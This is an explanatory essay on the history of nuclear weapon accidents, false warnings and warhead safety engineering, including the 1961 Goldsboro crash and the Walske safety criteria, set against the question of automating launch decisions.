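# Nuclear weapon accidents, false alarms and lost warheads, and what they imply for automating launch decisions

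## What counts as a nuclear accident, and how is a launch ordered?

A nuclear weapon accident is an unexpected event in which a nuclear weapon, or part of one, burns, breaks open, goes missing or nearly goes off. Since 1950, bombers carrying nuclear weapons have crashed and caught fire, crews have dropped bombs into the sea and onto farmland, and warning systems have falsely reported missile attacks. No known accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and no false warning has caused a launch.

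The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes how armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence into all their operations. They may eventually use it in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people, links and procedures through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. Deciding whether machines should have a role in launch decisions has to start with what counts as an accident and how the existing arrangements have failed.

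### Four kinds of failure

The simplest case is a weapon damaged by fire, a fall, crushing or a stray electrical current. The worry is that it will produce a nuclear yield, which is energy from a nuclear reaction rather than from the conventional explosive inside the weapon. A lost weapon is one its owners cannot recover, usually because a crew jettisoned it or it went down with an aircraft or submarine.

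A false warning is a report from a warning system of an attack that is not happening, and it need not involve a weapon. A launch that should not have taken place is accidental if nobody meant it, as when a wiring fault fires a rocket, and unauthorised if somebody meant it but had no right to order it. It is mistaken if the right person gives a valid order in response to an attack that is not real, in which case every lock and code may work as designed.

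One of these failures can cause another. A false warning matters mainly because it could lead to a mistaken launch, and an accidental explosion of a weapon could do the same. A 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the electrical and safety engineering in American warheads, warned that "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes that study among its declassified documents.

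The US Navy's 1978 code words also separated accidents by whether they might start a war. NUCFLASH meant an accidental or unauthorised event, involving a possible detonation, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Broken Arrow, now the more familiar term, meant an accident without that risk. Neither term covers a false warning or a leader's valid order in response to one.

### Always and never

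The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the underlying design problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes the "always" requirement to deterrence, which is commonly thought to depend on retaliation being certain even after a surprise attack. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked the military commands to do the impossible.

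Safety and quick reaction conflict partly for mechanical reasons. Each lock or switch between an order and an explosion is another part that may fail when a genuine order comes, while measures that make a fast response more certain tend to remove safeguards against accidents. General Thomas Power, who ran the American bomber force, complained in 1959 about some of the safety controls on his bombs and wanted "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction.

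Designers of the first American nuclear weapons gave priority to "always", the requirement that a weapon work whenever it was used. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that Los Alamos originally aimed for no more than one dud in 50,000 uses, because the country had enough nuclear material for only a few bombs. Designers duplicated components to meet that target. When material became plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee relaxed the target to one dud in 100. Stevens, who spent three decades on weapon safety at Sandia, adds that designers in those years were not concerned about an accidental nuclear explosion in peacetime, because of the way the bombs could be taken apart.

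In an implosion weapon, conventional high explosive surrounds the nuclear material. Reese explains in *DoD nuclear mishaps* that detonators all over the surface must fire at the same moment, so that the shock wave squeezes the material evenly until a chain reaction can run. In the early bombs, called capsule weapons, the nuclear core travelled separately as a capsule, which the crew inserted only in preparation for an attack. Without its capsule, a bomb could burn or explode but could not produce a nuclear yield. Stevens calls this control absolute unless someone deliberately inserted the capsule without permission, and even then the military would first have had to get it from a civilian custodian. The protection began to weaken before designers abandoned it, because some later capsule weapons had a mechanism that drove the core into place in flight. Capsules also came to hold more nuclear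 material, which reduced the margin of safety.

Sealed-pit weapons, introduced in the mid-1950s, keep the core permanently inside the explosive, which makes better use of scarce material and leaves the weapon ready for immediate use. Safety now depended on devices in the weapon, which had some probability of failing. Sandia wrote in a 1959 study that safety had become a matter of "playing percentages". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, called the risk of an inadvertent detonation a "negligible factor", and a briefer told President Eisenhower that the probability approached zero.

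Two accidents show the difference between a bomb carried without its capsule and a sealed-pit bomb. In August 1950 a B-29 crashed and burned at an air base in California with a bomb aboard but no capsule, so there was no nuclear core to set off. After 12 to 15 minutes of fire the bomb's high explosive detonated, and the crash and blast together killed 19 people. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four sealed-pit bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain. The explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation back to its own territory. The best-known case in which an accident nearly caused a nuclear explosion, at Goldsboro in North Carolina in 1961, also involved sealed-pit bombs.

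### From sensor to crew

Besides the danger that a damaged weapon goes off without an order, there is the danger of a launch order that should never have been given. To see where such an order could arise, one has to follow the process from its beginning. A machine can take one of four roles in this process. It can inform by presenting data, recommend by ranking the options, decide by making the choice with no person involved, or execute by carrying out a choice already made.

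No government publishes an exact launch timetable. The times given here are round figures long used in public discussion of the American system, and are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Missile flight time sets the outer limit. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten to fifteen minutes.

**Sensor.** Satellites pick up the heat of rocket exhaust within a minute or so of launch. Radars confirm it several minutes later, once the missiles climb into view. Machines already do this work, and their role is to inform, but somebody has to decide the threshold above which a signal counts as a missile.

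**Assessment.** Duty officers then have a few minutes to judge whether the report is valid. They can check whether the equipment is working, whether a second kind of sensor shows the same thing, and whether an attack is plausible that day. Software could recommend an answer by attaching a confidence figure to the warning. It would be deciding the answer if its assessment went up the chain of command and no officer could stop it.

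**Conference.** If the report is not dismissed, senior commanders and eventually the national leader join a telephone conference, which takes several more minutes. The false warning of November 1979 got as far as a conference of senior officers. A machine could inform the participants, or recommend a response by drawing up the options and putting one first.

**The leader's decision.** In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He can wait or launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. He has perhaps ten of the original thirty minutes to decide, after subtracting the time already spent and the time still needed to send the order and fire. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, he may have almost no time. A machine might recommend a choice at this point, but one that made the decision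 itself would be an automated launch system in the full sense. The nearest human equivalent is predelegation, the practice of giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

**The authenticated order.** The leader proves his identity with a code, and a command centre turns his choice into a short coded message, all within a minute or two. Machines can do nearly all of this. Authentication confirms who gave the order but not whether the attack is real, so it does not prevent a mistaken launch.

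The crew check the launch order against codes they hold and then act together. Reese describes dual switches that require two people to consent before a weapon can arm or launch, and a separate "intent" switch that a person must close by hand. Land-based missiles can launch within a few minutes of the order, while submarines need longer. Some older systems were faster. A BOMARC air-defence missile that burned in New Jersey in 1960 had been kept ready to launch in two minutes. A machine could also carry out this last step, replacing the two people.

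After a missile is launched, automatic devices already help determine whether its warhead can explode. According to Reese, some warheads cannot arm until the missile's guidance system sends a "good guidance" signal, and others contain switches that stay open until they sense the acceleration of a real flight. These devices serve the "never" half of the dilemma because they can only prevent an explosion, so they are a poor precedent for a machine that can start a launch.

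The usual terms for human control come from conventional weapons. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when the weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise the targets it engages. A human on the loop supervises the system and can step in to stop an automated action. With a human out of the loop, the system is fully automated. For nuclear weapons, a human in the loop therefore means that the weapon cannot be used unless a person authorises it.

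That is a real constraint, but it applies only to deciding on a launch and executing it. A president who authorises a launch based on a machine's assessment, choosing from options a machine has ranked, is still in the loop. The nuclear powers that have pledged to keep human control have not agreed on a common definition of it that would settle how much of the work before the decision a machine may do.

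### The official list and its gaps

Most of what the public knows about nuclear weapon accidents comes from one American list, which has grown over time. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, give its length as 17 accidents in 1968, 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. The 1977 figure is slightly uncertain, because the Defense Department's own introduction, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), puts it at 26. The introduction also describes a further summary written after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas in September 1980. That explosion also prompted the full list of 32, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

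Only one accident on the final list, the Titan II explosion, happened after 1968, so the near-doubling came almost entirely from officials searching old files and reclassifying what they found. They also removed events. The 1968 list included a Terrier warhead that fell about eight feet aboard a Navy ship in 1966 and was dented, but officials downgraded the event to a "significant incident" when they compiled the later list.

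Under the department's definition, an accident is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that results in any of these:

- an accidental or unauthorised launch that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation, or the burning, of a weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- seizure, theft or loss, including jettisoning
- a public hazard, "actual or implied"

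These categories are based mostly on visible harm, which is a poor guide to how close a weapon came to a nuclear explosion. Stevens describes a 1962 case in which four Mk 28 hydrogen bombs, just unloaded from an aircraft at an overseas base, were found with their high-voltage switches armed. A seven-month investigation traced the fault to a loose nut in a junction box, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line and so bypassed the aircraft's arming control. Nothing burned or leaked, and the Defense Department did not count the incident as an accident.

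The list includes a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two capsules in carrying cases and no bomb. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of these accidents, said in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) that 16 of the 32 could not have led to a nuclear detonation.

The department left out some events that seem to fit even its own wording. In January 1961, at Lakenheath in England, a fighter's fuel tanks fell onto the runway and ignited, and the fire engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Both governments had denied that this happened, but Schlosser found the case through a freedom of information request. Maggelet and Oskins point to four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, at least two of which the department had announced to the press at the time. They use a 1957 definition, under which major mechanical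 damage was enough to count as an accident, and find about 66 American cases.

A study for Sandia found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons had been involved in incidents and accidents between 1950 and 1968. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* repeats this figure without naming its source. It does not contradict the 32, because it counts individual weapons, several of which could be on one aircraft, and includes incidents that fell short of the official definition.

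A 225-page Pentagon document that Schlosser obtained allows a better comparison. It records about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, while the official list has 21 entries for the same period, or roughly one for every fifty events in the longer record. Schlosser describes many of those events as trivial. So 1,200 is far too high as a count of near-explosions, and 32 could be too high or too low.

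There is little comparable data for other nuclear states. Maggelet and Oskins count six accidents in the Soviet Union, four involving submarines, and none with British weapons. Six is implausibly few for an arsenal that at its peak was larger than the American one, and the low count more likely reflects secrecy than safety. Schlosser would not give a total for Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, and suggested that a country's industrial accident rate might be the best available proxy.

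## How close have damaged weapons come to a nuclear explosion?

A damaged weapon could produce a nuclear yield in two ways. Fire or impact may set off the conventional explosive at one spot, which in some older designs might have been enough to start a nuclear reaction. Or the accident may operate the weapon's own arming and firing system, so that all the detonators fire together and the weapon gives its full yield. In *The final switch*, the historian of science Wellerstein (2013) argues that this second possibility answers a common objection, that a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion because an implosion bomb works only if its explosive goes off everywhere at once. The objection is irrelevant, he argues, when the bomb's own firing circuit would set it off. The best-documented case of a crash starting a bomb's firing circuit is the loss of a B-52 near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in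 January 1961.

### Goldsboro, 24 January 1961

The bomber was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed aircraft in the air around the clock in case of a surprise attack. It carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. H. D. Bickelman, who went to the crash site for Sandia, reconstructed the flight in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The pilot stayed over the ocean to burn off fuel, but the leak widened and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot still had control and headed inland to land. At about 10,000 feet, while he was testing how the aircraft handled, the wing failed. Five of the eight crew survived. They reported that when they bailed out, both bombs were still aboard and every switch was set to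 "safe".

Several safeguards were supposed to keep the bombs inert until the crew intended to use them. The cockpit had two controls, both sealed in the safe position. Stevens explains that the second control required another crew member to confirm the intention to release, and that Sandia's engineers had wanted it because they thought it was too easy to arm a bomb. Safing pins on each bomb held a set of arming rods in place. The crew could remove the pins from the cockpit by pulling a lanyard.

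As the fuselage twisted and tore, it pulled the lanyards. The first bomb then went through nearly every step it would have in an attack. Its arming rods came out as it left the aircraft, and a small generator sent a pulse of current into the bomb. The low-voltage battery started. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, the timer ran to the end and the high-voltage battery fired. The bomb landed upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute caught in the trees. A Sandia engineer said in an internal film that "when it hit the ground, it tried to fire." According to a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, which Wellerstein reproduces, a crush switch delivered the signal to fire after the bomb landed.

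The bomb did not explode because its arm/safe switch, which responded to a signal from the cockpit, was still at "safe".

At Goldsboro, nearly all the safety devices other than the arm/safe switch had worked correctly. They were designed to prevent an explosion until the bomb had left the aircraft and fallen some distance, which it had. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a Sandia paper (Donnell, 2011), notes that such accidents "may mimic the flight environment". A bomb experiences much the same conditions whether somebody drops it or the aircraft disintegrates around it, so a safeguard that checks for the conditions of normal use gives no protection against an accident that reproduces them. Similarly, switches that require the acceleration of flight don't protect a missile warhead if the missile is launched by mistake. Only a device that depends on a human decision, as the arm/safe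 switch did, can distinguish deliberate use from such an accident.

Parker Jones, a nuclear safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. His memo, which Schlosser obtained and the *Guardian* published in 2013, corrected a popular account that gave the bomb six safety mechanisms. Jones counted four. According to Bateman's summary of the memo in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, two of the four were "not effective in the air" and a third failed during the fall. A different summary, quoted in the forum thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, attributes the failure of two mechanisms to the break-up of the aircraft. The physical evidence fits that version at least for the safing pins, which the break-up pulled out. In both versions, one working mechanism remained, which Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

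He also thought the accident could happen again in much the same way. He wrote that a B-52 that disintegrates in the air is likely to release its bombs much as it would in an ordinary drop (reported in Lincoln Daily News, 2013). He concluded that the Mark 39 Mod 2 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert in the B-52 (quoted in KVPR, 2013).

### Was it really one switch?

The two bombs are easy to confuse. The National Security Archive first thought the second bomb had come closer to a nuclear explosion, then corrected its account within two days after hearing from Schlosser.

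The second bomb's parachute never opened, so the bomb fell freely and buried itself. The impact stopped its timer after only 12 to 15 seconds, before the high-voltage battery had fired, so unlike the first bomb it had no power to detonate. The recovery team dug up its arm/safe switch and found that the indicator read "arm", whereas the first bomb's switch had stayed on safe. Bickelman reported that the impact had wrecked the inside of the second bomb's switch, and that every indication was that its electrical contacts had never moved to the armed position. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also attributes the reading to damage.

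Michael Maggelet, one of the two compilers of the list of 66 accidents, rejects the "one step away" story altogether. In *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, Maggelet (2013) points out that the switch could turn only if two crew members applied power from the aircraft at a specific voltage and current for a specific time. An unnamed weapons expert told Breaking Defense (2013) that the story was "hype". *Brush with Catastrophe?*, a web page on the accident, concludes that the bomb could not have fired, because nobody had thrown the cockpit switch and the aircraft's break-up had not activated it, but that no other known accident came as close to a full nuclear detonation.

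The objection about aircraft power is correct for an intact aircraft. Jones was worried about one that was breaking up, where a short circuit might have put current onto the arming line while the bomb was still connected. There is good evidence that such faults could happen. The Sandia film mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which the ready-safe switch, another name for the same device, had operated inadvertently. In the 1962 case of the four Mk 28 bombs, a loose nut was enough to arm their switches. According to Donnell, engineers had assumed that a short circuit would just make a weapon a dud. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably when burned or crushed, and that some short circuits caused further, more dangerous faults.

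This evidence is not enough to estimate the probability of a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro. Estimating it from the thirty-odd incidents would require knowing how many switches were in service and how many of the incidents were due to human error. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, told a meeting in January 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "the failure of two wires to cross". His remark expresses Jones's worry vividly but doesn't show how likely the wires were to touch.

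The number of barriers is also less certain than the slogan suggests. Bickelman found that the first bomb had a high-voltage safing switch as well as the low-voltage arm/safe switch, and that both were at "safe". Hansen adds, in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, that the unit that fires the detonators had not charged and that no tritium, the gas that boosts the yield, had entered the core. A critic can count each of these as a further step the bomb still had to take, but a step is a separate barrier only if it can stop the sequence independently. The two switches amount to a single barrier if the high-voltage switch would have followed once the arm/safe switch turned. If it needed its own signal, Jones's count is one too low. Bickelman, who recorded the position of both, credited the arm/safe switch alone with preventing full operation and called it the primary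 safing device. Brodie gave the same explanation in 1987, and the reports that the National Security Archive (2022) published in fuller form also support it. The people who examined the parts therefore strongly support the claim that one switch prevented the explosion, though this does not mean that the switch was likely to fail.

Other details have gone wrong in retelling. The bombs had a yield of about 4 megatons, not the 24 given in many accounts, including Bateman's. The one full test of the design yielded 3.8. McNamara said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of seven steps, which differs from both the six mechanisms of the popular version and Jones's four. The recovered parts showed that the second bomb's conventional explosive had not detonated on impact, although Brodie wrote that it had, and people at the site had thought so because of the crater. Hansen found that the Pentagon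 official who first reported a detonation to Congress withdrew the claim two days later.

An explosion would have been a disaster on any of these counts. The first bomb would have exploded at ground level, which produces far more fallout than a burst in the air. In Wellerstein's model, the fallout reaches hazardous levels over tens of thousands of square miles and fatal levels over nearly a thousand.

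When the aircraft crashed, Sandia had already designed a modification, Alt 197, that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident, and the kits were in the supply system waiting for the Air Force to install them. The modification included removing the lanyards, which General Power had proposed in 1959 because they were inconvenient in operation. After the crash, the Air Force took this type of bomb off alert and kept it in storage until crews had installed the modification. Stevens knew of no procedure, either then or when he wrote four decades later, for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons promptly.

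### Accidents with no core to set off

Many other accidents involved capsule weapons without their cores.

The best-known accident happened at Mars Bluff, South Carolina, on 11 March 1958, when a B-47 was carrying an unarmed bomb overseas. A crew member went into the bomb bay to deal with a locking pin that had not engaged and accidentally grabbed the emergency release. The bomb fell through the doors, and its conventional explosive detonated near Walter Gregg's house, damaging it and injuring several people. A nuclear explosion was impossible because there was no capsule in the bomb or on the aircraft.

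Ten months earlier, another bomb had fallen from an aircraft in New Mexico, also while somebody was handling a locking pin. Crews at that time removed the pin during take-off and landing so that they could drop the weapon in an emergency. According to the Defense Department's summary, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, the bomb fell as a B-36 approached Kirtland Air Force Base, and its explosive left a crater about 25 feet across. The capsule holding the nuclear core was on the aircraft, and the accident could not have caused a nuclear explosion only because the crew had followed the rule against inserting it. The aircraft at Mars Bluff carried no core, so no mistake by its crew could have made a nuclear explosion possible.

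By January 1958 some flights no longer had even that separation. During a practice take-off at an overseas base, probably Sidi Slimane in Morocco, a wheel casting failed on a B-47 and a fuel tank ruptured. The aircraft carried one weapon in "strike configuration", meaning ready for an attack. Firefighters fought the blaze for the ten minutes their rules allowed when a weapon contained high explosive, then left, and the aircraft burned for seven hours. The explosive did not detonate, but the fire left radioactive contamination around the wreck, which crews removed along with the asphalt beneath it.

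### Accidents with the core inside

Once the core was permanently in place, every serious fire or crash raised the possibility of some nuclear yield. No published evidence shows that a firing sequence in the cases below got as far as it did at Goldsboro. The main concern was whether fire or impact would set off the explosive, and how the core would then behave. Designers dealt with this danger through one-point safety.

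Later the same year as the Moroccan fire, a B-47 carrying a Mark 39 bomb caught fire on take-off near Abilene, Texas. The bomb's explosive detonated without a nuclear yield. Schlosser identifies this as the second crash McNamara had in mind in 1963.

In June 1960, a tank of high-pressure helium burst inside a BOMARC air-defence missile at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey and broke open the fuel tanks. The fire destroyed the missile and its warhead. The warhead had its core inside, but its explosive burned without detonating, and the Defense Department reported that the nuclear safety devices had worked as designed. Water from the fire hoses carried plutonium out of the shelter. The department said the contamination was limited to the area directly under the weapon and a strip about 100 feet long.

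**Johnston Island, 1962.** The four Thor missile failures that Maggelet and Oskins want on the official list were unusual because the warheads were supposed to explode, in high-altitude nuclear tests. In early June, the ground station lost track of the first missile. Later that month, the second missile's engine stopped about a minute into the flight. The third missile failed on its launch pad in July, and the fourth went out of control in October. Each time, the range safety officer acted in time to prevent a nuclear explosion, using equipment installed for that purpose to destroy both missile and warhead without any nuclear yield. Debris or fire contaminated the island with plutonium in every case but the first, most heavily in the July failure on the pad.

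In January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker while refuelling above the Spanish coast at Palomares, and seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell free, and three came down on land. The National Security Archive's account says that the explosive in three bombs detonated, but the official summary says that it detonated in two and that searchers recovered the third bomb on land undetonated. The explosions scattered plutonium over fields and houses but produced no nuclear yield because the impact did not fire all the detonators at once.

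The fourth bomb fell into the Mediterranean. A local fisherman had seen a parachute come down and pointed out the place, but the Navy still took about two months to find the bomb, using a small crewed submarine. The bomb slipped down an underwater slope during the first attempt to lift it, and the Navy did not bring it up until 7 April. Unredacted quotes a description of the search as "the most expensive, intensive, harrowing and feverish" of its kind. The Spanish government wanted to keep the involvement of nuclear weapons quiet, so Air Force press officers had to tell reporters that they had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb".

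**Thule, January 1968.** Seat cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire in a B-52 over Greenland, and the crew had to abandon the aircraft. It crashed onto the sea ice near Thule air base carrying four hydrogen bombs. One man died. The official summary says fire destroyed the bombs. Later accounts say the bombs' conventional explosive also detonated, which would better explain how far the plutonium spread. There was no nuclear yield. Crews spent about four months removing some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

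The bomber was there to monitor the early-warning radar at Thule. According to the National Security Archive, the Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 over the station at all hours so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. A nuclear accident at the base could have cut off contact with both the radar and the aircraft, giving headquarters good reason to suspect an attack. This is the clearest recorded example of how a weapon accident might have caused a false warning.

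The BBC later suggested that only three of the bombs had been destroyed and that a whole one might still be missing. In a study for the Danish Institute for International Studies, Svend Aage Christensen argued that all four broke up and that the underwater search was for one component, the "spark plug", a piece of uranium-235 about the size of a marshal's baton from the second stage of one bomb. The searchers never found it. The National Security Archive finds Christensen's case convincing. His explanation is also simpler, because it accounts for the search without requiring a whole bomb to have survived the crash.

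The United States ended airborne alert in 1968, seven years after Goldsboro. The Defense Department cited the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack.

Missiles in silos were also hazardous. In 1964, someone checking a Minuteman missile in South Dakota for a fault repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which fired a small rocket that knocked the warhead loose. The warhead fell 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. According to the National Security Archive's documents, Sandia's specialists worried as much about the recovery as about the fall, because static electricity from the crane might have reached the damaged warhead. The team eventually lifted it out in a nylon cargo net.

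The accident near Damascus, Arkansas, was far more violent. A repairman working on a Titan II missile dropped a wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 others and hurling the warhead out of the silo. The warhead's explosive did not detonate, its core remained inside and nothing leaked from it. This was a good result, since nobody had designed the warhead for such an accident. But Sandia had already listed the B53, a bomb closely related to the Titan's warhead, among four weapons needing urgent attention because of "nuclear detonation safety concerns". The Defense Department had accepted the recommendations in principle only the year before the accident.

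### Design, procedure and chance

Even the weapon designers could not calculate how close the sealed-pit accidents came to a nuclear yield. Brodie's review describes a formal 1970s study of the stockpile, which found that nobody could predict, for any weapon, the point at which certain accident conditions would cause a nuclear detonation. Officials could correctly reply that no such detonation had occurred, but they could not tell from this how much was due to the weapons' design.

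The table separates three things that stopped these accidents from becoming worse: design, procedure and chance. Design means a feature of the weapon or its delivery system, and procedure means something people did or a rule they followed. Chance means anything nobody had arranged or could have guaranteed. The entries for chance are less certain than the rest because they are judgements about what else could have happened.

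| Accident | Could it have produced a nuclear yield? | Design | Procedure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Bluff, 1958 | No, there was no core aboard | The core was removable | The crew flew without the capsule | No part in preventing yield, though a closer impact could have killed the family |
| BOMARC, 1960 | Possibly, if the explosive had detonated | Safety devices held | Little effect once the fire began | The explosive burned and did not detonate |
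| Goldsboro, first bomb, 1961 | Yes, at full yield | The arm/safe switch needed its own signal | The crew had left the controls at "safe" | No stray current turned the switch during the break-up |
| Goldsboro, second bomb, 1961 | Much less likely | The firing battery needed the timer to finish | The crew had left the controls at "safe" | The parachute failed, so the bomb hit the ground before the timer finished |
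| Johnston Island, 1962 | Yes, the warheads were meant to explode | A destruct system was fitted | The safety officer used it in time | Where the plutonium fell |
| Palomares, 1966 | Possibly | Detonation of the explosive on impact gave no yield | The bombs were not armed | The collision did not arm a falling bomb |
| Thule, 1968 | Possibly | The bombs broke up without yield | The bombs were not armed | Fire and impact did not create a path to the firing system |
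| Damascus, 1980 | Possibly | The warhead stayed intact | Evacuation protected people but not the warhead | The blast threw the warhead clear without setting off its explosive |

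## How were warheads made safer, and what supports a one-in-a-billion claim?

In 1955, several years before Goldsboro, a US Army office tried to quantify the acceptable risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. It listed the major catastrophes of the previous fifty years in the United States and used the deaths or property destruction from each to estimate what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar harm. It then worked out how often disasters of each size had happened. The office reasoned that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

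The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) gives the resulting limits. In peacetime, they ranged from one explosion in 100,000 years for weapons above 10 megatons to one in 20 years for weapons below a kiloton. The limit for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons was one in 125 years.

Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, tried to reconstruct the first of these figures. Starting from 500 American deaths a year from natural disasters, he found that the limit made sense only if a single explosion killed 50 million people, roughly a third of the population, and he suspected sloppy work. But the 1957 report explains that the peacetime limits were about a tenth of the actual disaster rate, and that the Army proposed accepting the full rate only in wartime. This lowers the implied toll to 5 million, which is high for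 one bomb but not absurd. Hellman's shorter post for the Federation of American Scientists says the limits were based on deaths from natural disasters. His longer analysis acknowledges that this is an inference, and the 1957 report also mentions property damage.

These limits applied to the whole country for a year, but a designer needs a limit for one weapon. To get it, the Project multiplied the acceptable number of explosions a year by a weapon's years in service and divided by the number of weapons. If the country accepts one explosion in 500 years and owns 10,000 weapons that each serve for ten years, the limit for each weapon is a one-in-500,000 chance of exploding over its life.

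The Project recommended that each weapon's risk of explosion be less than one in 10 million over its life, from all causes, including human error and sabotage. If that made a weapon militarily unusable, looser limits would apply. A weapon ready for use, such as one on a loaded aircraft, could have a risk of one in 50,000 if its yield was above 10 kilotons and one in 10,000 if it was smaller. The Project calculated that, for a hypothetical stockpile, this gave a 78 per cent chance that no ready weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons would explode by accident in ten years, which means it was prepared to accept a 22 per cent chance that at least one would.

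### One in a million, per what?

By the late 1960s, agencies were using such figures in different ways. Weaver recalls in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that it was unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies also treated the rarity of accidents as part of a weapon's safety, while others considered only how the weapon would behave once an accident had happened.

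One-point safety had a similar problem. The 1963 requirement was absolute. If the explosive went off by any means other than the normal arming and firing signals, the nuclear yield could not exceed the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) uses the same threshold for a "significant" yield. But in 1967 and 1968, designers were discussing a case where a detonation starting at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. They could still get one in a million by assuming that the chance of a detonation starting there was also one in 1,000 and multiplying the two.

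The wording the Defense Department sent to the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1968 ruled this out. It required that, if the explosive detonates from any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The worst point therefore has to meet the limit, however unlikely a detonation is to start there.

Three weeks earlier Carl Walske, who chaired the department's Military Liaison Committee, had set limits on nuclear detonations caused by faults in a weapon's components. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces these Walske criteria:

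- In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each exposure or accident.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which must come before the final arming and firing steps. For a missile warhead, this signal was the acceleration of launch. The limits also assume that the weapon receives no other signals except specified ones, such as those used for monitoring. The weapon must remain both safe and reliable in a normal environment, but only safe after an accident. A later Energy Department version, quoted by Donnell, sets the second limit for each "credible" accident, which leaves room for dispute over which accidents count.

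The Pentagon's longer record lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents in a decade. If each had exposed one weapon to accident conditions, and each weapon had just met Walske's second limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion in that decade would have been about one in 1,000. Nobody had designed the weapons of that period to meet such a limit.

Walske's second limit assumes an accident has happened, so nobody can meet it by claiming that accidents are rare. This is sensible, because estimates of accident rates can be badly wrong. In the mid-1960s NASA assumed that about one Apollo launch in 1,000 would end in an abort. The figure mattered because the spacecraft were to carry plutonium power sources. Gene Blake, a Sandia engineer, argued from Sandia's experience with rockets that one in ten was more realistic, and designers protected the power sources accordingly. Apollo 13 aborted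 in 1970, and its plutonium probably lies intact at the bottom of the Pacific.

The criteria cover component malfunctions, but the Project had guessed in 1957 that human error would cause about ten times as many accidental explosions as random component failure. The criteria also cover some human errors, such as a dropped tool or a bad landing, because these expose the weapon to fire or impact. They do not cover a crew sending the pre-arm signal by mistake.

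### Four principles

In 1968, the year of the Thule crash, Sandia set up a group to examine whether its designs were safe enough. The group found it could not calculate the probabilities Walske had asked for, because too few weapons had been in accidents and the possible accidents varied too much. So it studied how components behaved when they burned or broke, and filled a "burned board room" with the results to show visiting officials. Within two years, according to Weaver, it had a new approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), which rests on isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

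Isolation means surrounding the parts essential to a nuclear detonation with barriers that keep out any energy that could set them off. If a crash damages an aircraft's wiring and sends current to the wrong place, the barriers stop it. But the weapon must still work when its owners want to use it, so the barriers need some way to let energy through.

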